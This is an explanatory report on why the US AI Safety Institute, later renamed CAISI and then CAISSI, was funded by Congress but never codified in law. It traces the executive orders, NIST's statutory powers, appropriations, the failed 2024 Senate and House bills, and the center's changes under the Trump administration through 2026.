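# The mistaken belief that Congress codified the US AI Safety Institute in law

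## How the institute was set up and paid for without its own law

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a federal office that evaluates advanced AI models and develops methods and standards for testing them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The department announced the institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

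A Secretary of Commerce set up the institute using powers and money that Congress had already given to NIST. Contrary to a common belief, Congress has paid for the institute but has not codified it. Codifying it would mean passing a law that establishes the institute and states its duties, so that only another law could abolish it. Members have introduced bills to do this, including the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, but none has become law.

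The mistake is easy to make because an appropriation is also a law. Congress passed acts that funded the institute, and a reader can wrongly infer that Congress also passed an act creating it. Four legal instruments are involved, and they differ most in who can undo them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What it does | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Instructs federal agencies, within the powers they have by law | The same president or a later one, by a new order |
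| Departmental decision | A cabinet secretary or agency head | Arranges a department's staff and work, including its offices and their names | That official or a successor, with no vote in Congress |
| Appropriation | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Lets an agency spend money, usually for one fiscal year | It runs out by itself; Congress can also cancel unspent money |
| Authorizing statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Establishes a body or program and states its duties | Congress, by passing another law |

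The table doesn't include committee votes because they don't change the law. A committee that reports a bill only sends it to the full House or Senate.

### The order and the announcement

In *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden assigned NIST a list of tasks but did not name the institute or tell the Department of Commerce to form a new office for them. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing safe AI systems and to extend NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, to generative AI. The same section covered benchmarks for auditing what AI systems can do, procedures for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws) and help in making testing environments available. Other sections added work on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on privacy guarantees.

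Biden set up other bodies in the same order, which makes the institute's omission significant. Section 12 begins "There is established" and creates a White House AI Council. Biden also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an advisory committee called the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose name could be confused with the institute's. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to form an AI task force, and the Secretary of Energy had to open a coordinating office.

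According to ANSI (2023), the private body that coordinates American standards work, the Commerce Department announced the institute two days later, on 1 November, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, where Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was a participant. In its press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the department cited no statute and said it would set up the institute through NIST to support the responsibilities Biden had just assigned to the department. The planned work followed the order closely: standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and testing environments for researchers. A day later, NIST (2023) described the institute as part of its response to the order.

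"Created by executive order" is therefore imprecise. The order gave the department its reason for creating the institute, and officials presented it that way. NIST describes the institute as established "at the direction of President Biden" in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the bulletin that names Elizabeth Kelly as the first director. Biden may well have given that direction, but it is not in the text he signed. This mattered when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the order had been the institute's charter, the institute would have lost its legal basis that day. Instead, it continued inside NIST, and the Commerce Department renamed it more than four months later.

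### The powers NIST already had

Federal agencies need legal authority for what they do, but they do not need a separate statute for every office. Congress usually assigns duties to a department or an agency head and leaves the internal organization to them. A general provision, section 301 of title 5 of the US Code, lets the head of a department make rules for how the department distributes and performs its business. An office that a secretary sets up this way is lawful as long as its work falls within the agency's duties and the agency has money it may spend on that work.

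NIST already had legal duties on AI. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2021, the yearly defense bill to which members often attach unrelated measures. Section 5301 added an AI mission to the statute that governs NIST. NIST must advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI, and must support technical standards for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias in training data and applications. Congress also told NIST's director to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Biden's order later built on, and authorized the director to sign contracts and research agreements for the work.

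Nearly everything in the November 2023 announcement fits under that mission. Raimondo gave the work a name, a director and a staff, but NIST could have done it anyway. Biden's order could add urgency and deadlines, but not new statutory power or money. Its closing provisions acknowledge these limits by requiring agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations".

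As part of NIST, the institute had no more power than NIST itself. Section 5301 is about voluntary standards and doesn't let NIST force a company to hand over a model, so the institute had to test models by agreement with their developers. Section 4.2 of Biden's order did impose a requirement on companies, but it used a different statute, the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense. It required reports from companies developing the most powerful models, at first those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biden made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for requiring these reports and had NIST write the testing guidance.

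Section 5301 requires NIST to work on AI standards but does not specify which office must do it. A commerce secretary could close the institute, move its staff into NIST's laboratories, and still comply with the 2020 act.

### Where the money came from

Congress first funded the institute by name when it was four months old. The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024, combined six regular spending bills, including one for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies. An explanatory statement, in which appropriators tell agencies how they want the money divided, accompanied the act. Senator Patty Murray, then chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, submitted it for printing in the Congressional Record. The *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024) begins by describing the document as "an explanation" of the act. The institute's money, widely reported as up to $10 million,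 came through this statement.

The institute received a further $10 million over two years as a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their information technology. Congress created the fund in 2017, but a board of officials chooses the projects, so the institute got this loan without a vote in Congress on the institute. In his 2023 order, Biden had asked the board to consider giving AI projects priority for at least a year.

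For fiscal 2025, Congress funded the Commerce Department through a continuing resolution, which mostly carries the previous year's funding forward, instead of a regular spending bill. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes the reductions in that part of the budget to the removal of earmarks, money that members of Congress had reserved for projects in their own districts and states. The resolution had no new explanatory statement, so there were no new instructions about the institute that year.

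Congress returned to regular appropriations bills for fiscal 2026. The House passed H.R. 6938 by 397 to 28 and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on 23 January 2026 as Public Law 119-74, according to the legislative record in fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The House Appropriations Committee put NIST's total at $1.847 billion. In the explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, appropriators directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000", about half of one percent of NIST's budget, to expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

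The $55 million is a minimum, so NIST would fall short of what the appropriators asked if it spent $50 million on AI research. But the $10 million is a maximum, and NIST could spend nothing through CAISI and still be within "up to $10,000,000".

Readers can easily read too much into such a line. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a company's blog, described the $10 million as money for "a new" center and as creating "a dedicated institutional home" for AI standards work. But the center was by then more than two years old, counting its time under the earlier name, and the appropriators had used the verb "expand".

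Funding for fiscal 2027 is unsettled. On 12 November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its Commerce, Justice and Science bill. The bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup", the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. In the accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee includes NIST among the agencies whose AI initiatives it supports. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation notes in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the funding levels and the accompanying language are still undecided.

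### Why a line in a spending statement does not codify the institute

The committee's draft bill for 2027 would give the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, $590 million and require that "not less than $16,400,000 shall be for" enforcing trade duties against China. If Congress enacts that sentence, the agency will break the law by spending less than that amount on enforcing the duties. By contrast, the fiscal 2026 lines about CAISI that Federal Budget IQ quotes come from the explanatory statement, which is not part of the bill that Congress votes on and the president signs.

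The Supreme Court ruled on a closely similar arrangement in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had for years run a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. It paid for the program out of a lump-sum appropriation and kept Congress informed, but Congress had never written the program into a statute or appropriated money expressly for it. When the Service ended the program, families sued. The Court ruled unanimously that an agency may decide how to divide a lump sum, and that courts will not review the decision unless a statute restricts it. Committees' written expectations about how an agency will spend the money do not by themselves create a legal duty.

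Such statements still carry weight. Appropriations acts commonly contain a clause that treats the explanatory statement like the report of a House–Senate conference committee. That makes it good evidence of what Congress meant where the act is unclear. Congress can also make part of a statement binding by referring to it in the act, as it does with tables of earmarks. But agencies usually comply for a political reason. The committees that write the statement also write next year's bill, and an agency that ignores them can expect less money or a stricter condition. The executive branch also has some control over the money after a spending bill becomes law. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June, includes a timeline with an entry for the fiscal 2026 spending plan "under Executive Branch review".

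If Congress reserved $10 million for CAISI in the act itself, NIST could not use that sum for anything else. But the reservation would last only as long as the appropriation, and it would give the center no duties. Spending laws generally fund duties that are set out elsewhere. The 2027 draft, for example, provides money for trade activities "provided for by law".

A better argument for the belief is that Congress can ratify what an agency has done by knowingly paying for it. Courts accept this in some cases, but in *Ex parte Endo* (1944) the Supreme Court required that the appropriation plainly show an intention to grant the precise authority claimed. Even where courts find ratification, it does not oblige the Commerce Department to keep running the institute. It can help show that the department was allowed to run it, but that was hardly in doubt given section 5301.

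Congress could codify CAISI without a separate bill, since it often attaches authorizing provisions to large spending packages. The provision would have to contain words that establish the center. One bill introduced in the 119th U.S. Congress, for example, has a section headed "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", which begins by amending the definitions in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Members were still working on such language five months after Trump signed Public Law 119-74, which funded CAISI by name. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that "would put the federal AI standards office into law", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

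## The 2024 bills that would have written it into law

In 2024 a committee in each chamber of Congress approved a bill to codify the institute. Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What the Senate bill would have required

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 18 April 2024. Her main partner was Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. By December seven more senators had joined them, bringing the bill's supporters to four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent. The Democrats included Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader had the most say over what the Senate voted on.

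The committee later replaced the whole text, and the printed bill, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), contains both versions. In the approved version, section 101 would have added a section 22B to the statute that governs NIST, right after the section on NIST's AI mission. The new section said that within 90 days of enactment, NIST's director "shall establish an institute on artificial intelligence within the Institute" and call it the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. NIST already had such an institute because the Commerce Department had chosen to create one, but the word "shall" would have required one by law.

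Under section 22B, the institute would have assessed AI systems using public information or information companies volunteered. It would also have supported red-teaming, checked how well existing AI metrics work, and published guidance on attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with training data) and on detecting AI-generated content. The director would have had to form a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups within 180 days and consult it at least quarterly. The section would have given the director no new enforcement power. It would have exempted companies' confidential material from freedom-of-information requests and barred entities controlled by certain foreign governments from using the institute's resources.

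Cantwell's original text gave the institute its own director, with power to hire staff and sign contracts, and had the institute run regular evaluations of what AI systems can do. The approved version dropped the director's post and left the institute "supporting" red-teaming. Tsalidis and Klein (2024) compared the two chambers' bills in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. They warned that an institute with no named leader could struggle in its first year, and argued that it needed the capacity to test models itself.

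Much of S. 4178 had little to do with the institute, including its sections on prize competitions, public datasets, international alliances on standards, and testing facilities shared with the national laboratories. The approved version did not specify an amount of funding for the institute.

### How far the Senate bill got

To become law, a bill normally has to get through committee, pass the House and the Senate in identical form, and receive the president's signature. S. 4178 got through committee but went no further.

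Even that took eight months. The committee pulled the bill from a meeting planned for May, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). By late July, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments for the rescheduled meeting. One would have replaced all of S. 4178, Axios (2024) reported.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). Members call out their votes together in a voice vote, so the record doesn't show how Cruz or anyone else voted. The same day, the committee approved the CREATE AI Act, a bill on computing resources for researchers, by a roll call vote of 19 to 7.

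Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate on 18 December, when the session was almost over. It then went onto the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for a floor vote, as number 725. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the government's official entry for the bill, lists no later action. The Senate never voted on the bill.

### The House bill

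Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Ted Lieu (D-California), who led a House task force on AI, introduced H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), on 9 September 2024. Frank Lucas, who chaired the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, cosponsored the bill. Two days later the committee approved an amended version by voice vote, as Hendrix (2024) recorded in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The full House never voted on it.

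The table compares the text that the Senate committee approved with the House bill as introduced.

| | Senate bill, S. 4178 | House bill, H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline to establish it | 90 days after enactment | None |
| Head | Not stated | The head of NIST or a designee |
| Main duties | Assess AI systems, support red-teaming, develop testing methods, publish guidance on security and AI-generated content | Evaluate AI capabilities, research how to measure safety and reliability, help federal agencies manage AI risks |
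| Money | No sum for the institute | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| End date | None for the institute | Six years after enactment |

A spokesperson for the committee's Republicans called the House bill "stripped down", according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. The bill left out the testing facilities, prizes and international work because NIST could already do those things. Democratic staff saw a larger difference in how the two bills treated safety and misuse, but expected negotiators to settle it.

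The members argued mainly about money. The House bill's $10 million was an authorization of appropriations, which sets an amount Congress may later provide but doesn't itself provide the money. Lofgren said the bill "significantly underfunds" the work, and Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, proposed deleting the figure so that appropriators could provide more. Lucas replied that $10 million was twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work in fiscal 2024, and that deleting the figure would hand over "a blank check". Stevens withdrew the amendment. Lofgren also objected to the new name, which she thought would cause confusion at home and abroad.

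### The arguments over codification

Supporters wanted to protect the institute from a change of president. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrote that the institute's survival past that year was in some doubt unless Congress authorized it. MeriTalk loosely attributed the institute's creation to the order, but the concern was well founded because a new commerce secretary could have closed the institute anyway.

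Some Republicans had a more practical reason. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who signed on to the Senate bill in November, told NOTUS that federal agencies could not each hire their own AI experts and should be able to draw on a group at NIST (*Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*).

Cruz made the main case against the bill. At the July meeting, MeriTalk reported, he said it would codify a "radical" institute controlled by White House political staff and people from large technology companies. His prepared remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, described regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argued that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud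 the new bureaucracy because it protects them from smaller rivals. He predicted that heavy European-style regulation would push innovation to China, and said Congress should pass only narrow laws aimed at specific harms.

Cruz could point to endorsements of the bill that week from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which were reported by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. But his argument fits compulsory testing or licensing better than it fits S. 4178, which required nothing of AI companies. The bill would have placed the institute under NIST's director and given companies a supporting role through the consortium. Other agencies could still have turned NIST's voluntary standards into rules, and Cruz did complain that Biden had asked NIST to guide the standards by which agencies would regulate AI. The House bill would have addressed part of that concern by barring government agencies from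 regulating a company with information that the company had given NIST for the center's work.

The Senate committee rejected several of Cruz's amendments but adopted others, one of which became section 304. It would have given the White House science office seven days after enactment to forbid federal agencies from promoting any of 13 listed ideas. The list included general ideas, such as that one race or sex is superior to another, and ideas central to research on AI fairness, such as that developers should check their systems for unequal effects on protected groups before release. Critics saw this as an attempt to undo protections in Biden's order, according to IT Brew (2024). Another amendment, which Tsalidis and Klein attribute to Senator Ted Budd, would have kept China out of the bill's international alliances until the US Trade Representative found that China was meeting its World Trade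 Organization commitments.

### The last push and why it failed

On 21 October 2024, more than 60 companies, trade associations, nonprofits and universities wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, asking Congress to reconcile the two bills and pass one before the end of the year. SIIA (2024), a software trade association that signed the letter, published it. The other signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, Public Knowledge and the Federation of American Scientists. They wrote that legislation would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role, and that without it the United States risked letting other countries write the rules.

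On 5 November, Axios (2024) reported that Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson were negotiating a package of AI bills for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The Future of AI Innovation Act was among the bills the chambers hoped to pass. A week later, Axios (2024) counted only 24 legislative days remaining.

Sponsors hoped to attach the measure to the NDAA for fiscal 2025. Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "highly confident that at least part of it will be able to move", through the NDAA or some other bill. Lieu gave it "a reasonable shot". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on their task force, was less hopeful because he thought Republicans would refuse anything that might cost money or look like regulation.

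On 7 December the leaders of the two armed services committees released their compromise text of the NDAA, according to Akin's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024). K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) explains that the NDAA was probably the last chance to pass AI bills in that Congress, and that the negotiators left many of them out. The compromise text did not include the measure to codify the institute. Congress passed the NDAA on 18 December, the day Cantwell reported S. 4178, and Biden signed the NDAA before the end of the year. Its AI provisions mostly told defense agencies to run pilot programs and adopt AI for their own work, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*.

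The best evidence on why the measure failed comes from Axios (2024), which reported on 12 December that lawmakers had hoped to put several AI bills, such as the Future of AI Innovation Act, into must-pass legislation. Axios said that a few Senate Republicans had prevented this, including Cruz, who viewed the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Cruz had leverage because NDAA negotiators usually avoid unrelated measures that senior members of the responsible committee oppose. Lack of time also clearly hurt the bill. The committee had postponed its meeting more than once, and by the time it reported the bill there was almost no chance of a separate floor vote.

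Other explanations are more speculative. Axios reasoned after the election that Republicans had little incentive to bargain because they could wait until they controlled the Senate. That is plausible, but Obernolte and Rounds, both Republicans, still wanted the measure. Foster's explanation about money fits the Senate bill less well, because that bill set no sum for the institute. Congress would have had to resolve the differences between the two bills, but neither bill got far enough for those differences to become the obstacle.

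Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next. S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 therefore expired when the new Congress convened in January 2025, and the 2026 version of the Senate bill had to start the legislative process again from introduction.

### How a reader could think the bill became law

People in Washington often say that a committee "passed" a bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release of 31 July 2024, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, says the bill "codifies" the institute and "formally establishes" it. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024) has similar wording. Axios (2024) introduced its list on 31 July with "Here are the AI bills that senators approved". The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists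 the bill's status as "Passed by Full Committee", where "full" means the whole committee rather than a subcommittee, and does not refer to the full House.

None of these writers claimed that Congress had enacted either bill. But a reader who sees one of these phrases in a search result, without the word "committee" nearby, could reasonably think it had. The titles make this mistake easier, since a bill is called an "Act" from the day a member introduces it.

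Bill summaries create a similar problem because they tend to describe proposals in the present tense. In August 2024, IT Brew wrote that the legislation "establishes" the institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* says that section 101 "creates" the position of institute director. That summary covers the bill as introduced, so a reader who relied on it would be wrong about both the law and the version the committee approved, which had no such position.

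Writers also confuse funding with authorization. DLA Piper's account of the House meeting, *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024), refers to the "fiscal year 2024 authorization for the Safety Institute". Congress had appropriated money for the institute that year but had not authorized it. The same article correctly describes H.R. 9497 as a bill that would codify the institute.

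Reference pages can be wrong or unclear about these bills. FedScoop gives the Senate bill's number as S. 4769, which belongs to a different AI bill. *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, has a label for documents "proposed and/or enacted" by Congress that are "now defunct". A reader could take that to mean that H.R. 9497 was once in force. A public law number is a more reliable check, because every enacted public law receives one. The fiscal 2026 spending act is Public Law 119-74, while S. 4178 had only a bill number and a place on the Senate calendar.

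## How the Commerce Department recast the institute, and what a statute would have changed

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, he cancelled Biden's instructions to federal agencies but not the Commerce Department's own decision to set up the institute, which rested on powers NIST already had. NIST's main deadline under the order had already passed in July 2024.

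Trump did give the department a reason to reconsider the institute. In Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The department could have closed the institute on those grounds, but it waited until June and then kept the institute in a different form.

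Those months were uncertain for the staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in early February. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 recent hires, which added to the worry because almost everyone at the institute was a recent hire. Representative Obernolte told a House Science Committee hearing on 5 February that he would try again to codify the institute (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*).

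### Lutnick's announcement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes a plan, made at Trump's direction, to "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST. Lutnick cited no statute, and he needed no vote in Congress because an earlier commerce secretary had created the institute.

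Lutnick kept much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with AI developers, testing models for dangerous capabilities, writing guidelines, and coordinating with defense, energy and intelligence agencies. He told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also made it the government's main contact for AI companies that want their systems tested.

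The additions mostly concerned other countries. CAISI was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopt foreign systems, and check those systems for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and other covert behavior. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement.

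Lutnick removed "safety" from the name and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". His list left out the authentication of AI-generated content, which the department had planned in 2023. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out, in a comment cited in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, that the list also left out loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Leaving a topic out of a press statement doesn't forbid work on it, but staff can see from the omission what their superiors care about.

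Observers at the time saw more continuity than change. FedScoop judged the center's primary role "more or less the same". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The new emphasis became clearer in a March 2026 presentation, in which NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: adoption of AI in the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

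Lutnick renamed the existing institute rather than creating a new center. In his statement, he called the center "the agency formerly known as the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, dates the center's establishment to 2023 and credits Lutnick with updating its mandate. The center also kept the institute's Technology Modernization Fund loan, which predates the new name.

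### The AI Action Plan and the consortium

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI many more tasks. IFP sorted these and the tasks in Lutnick's announcement into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI systems at home and abroad, and sharing the findings. The tasks ranged from hackathons and research with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to testing Chinese models for propaganda. CAISI was also to help with a proposed center through which banks, utilities and other operators could warn one another of attacks that use AI.

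IFP estimated that this work would cost $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version. CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. IFP also noted that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall" in describing what agencies are to do. The White House could therefore add to CAISI's work as easily as Lutnick had, without requiring anyone to do it or funding it.

On 29 May 2026, NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organizations that had worked with the institute, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST (2026) announced the change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at 91 FR 32007, and cited the National AI Initiative Act, Trump's order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan. Only the first of these is a law, and Congress passed it almost three years before the institute existed.

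Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign amended agreements. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, much of the earlier work would continue in six task groups, including a restarted one on chemical and biological security. NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests the consortium had done little for some time.

### CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. According to anonymous accounts given to the Washington Post and quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the White House forced him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026)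 gives a milder version from a Commerce Department official, who said the department had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall instead. The accounts disagree about who made the decision, but nobody needed approval from Congress in either one.

In May the department took down without explanation a part of its website that described CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal does not show that the agreements ended, and Transformer's sources said CAISI continued to test advanced models.

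The halt to publication followed Executive Order 14409 on AI security, which Trump signed on 2 June. In it he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. He let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the center to stop publishing assessments until agencies put the order into effect, according to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry on The Standing, a site that tracks such decisions.

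Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised CAISI's published work on security flaws in Chinese models and asked both officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He could only ask, because no law required CAISI to publish its assessments.

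The halt was short, at least for Chinese models. NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of another Chinese model, followed six days later.

#### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Also in June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Export controls can cover access by foreigners inside the United States as well as shipments abroad. The government restricted both models to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

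CAISI belongs to the department that made this decision, but it had only a small part in it, and its tests appear to have had little influence. Transformer reported that CAISI staff seem to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributed the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the dispute also deepened a clash between Bessent and Cairncross over how to respond to AI.

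The Commerce Department administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, under a statute that Congress passed in 2018. NIST has no such power, so CAISI could supply evidence but could not make the decision.

#### A third name and more White House control

Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

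On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's six items almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

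Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The center still produces technical work, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from an AI system's help.

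### What the 2024 Senate bill would have prevented

If Congress had enacted S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in the form the Senate Commerce Committee approved, the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" would have been in law and Lutnick could not have abolished it. He might still have put another name on the website. Trump did something similar when he ordered officials to call the Department of Defense the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name. His September order on "super intelligence" has the same limit. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to "non-statutory documents" and defines the new term using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence.

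The bill would have only partly restricted the change of mission. NIST would have had to keep assessing AI systems, supporting red-teaming and publishing guidance on detecting AI-generated content. Lutnick left the last of these off his list. NIST would also have had to consult a consortium at least once a quarter, which probably wasn't happening if the consortium's work needed to "resume in earnest". But Lutnick could have added the work on China and on foreign regulation under NIST's existing powers. He could also have decided how many people worked on each duty, which would have shaped the institute more than the wording of the list.

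The bill would have given Burns no more protection than he had in April 2026, because the committee had removed the post of institute director from it. NIST's director and, in practice, the officials above them would still have chosen who ran the institute. The House bill would also have left the choice to them, since it put NIST's head or a designee in charge.

The halt to publication would probably have been lawful under the bill too. The bill required NIST to publish guidance, such as how to defend against data poisoning, and NIST could have done so while keeping its assessments of particular models private. To prevent the halt, Congress would have had to require the institute to publish those assessments. Even then, Congress would almost certainly have made an exception for classified information, and in June 2026 the White House was moving the most sensitive testing into a classified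 process.

The bill would not have raised the budget either, because it set no sum for the institute. The administration has asked for more money without a statute. Its fiscal 2027 request includes $27 million for CAISI, according to IFP. The department could have imposed the export controls even if the bill had passed, because it acted under a different statute and through a different bureau.

The bill would most clearly have barred a commerce secretary from closing the institute, which no secretary has done. Even that protection would have depended on officials obeying the law or courts enforcing it. Congress gave the US Agency for International Development a basis in statute in 1998, and the Trump administration still dismantled most of it in 2025.

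### Whether codification would be worth having

Supporters say a statute would bring stability. Transformer argues that codifying CAISI would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The claim about abolition is stronger, because most of the political interference in 2026 concerned appointments, publication and access to decision-makers, which the Senate bill did not cover. Transformer also writes that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". In early 2025, however, the institute's survival depended on a new secretary's decision, and a statute would have settled whether it continued.

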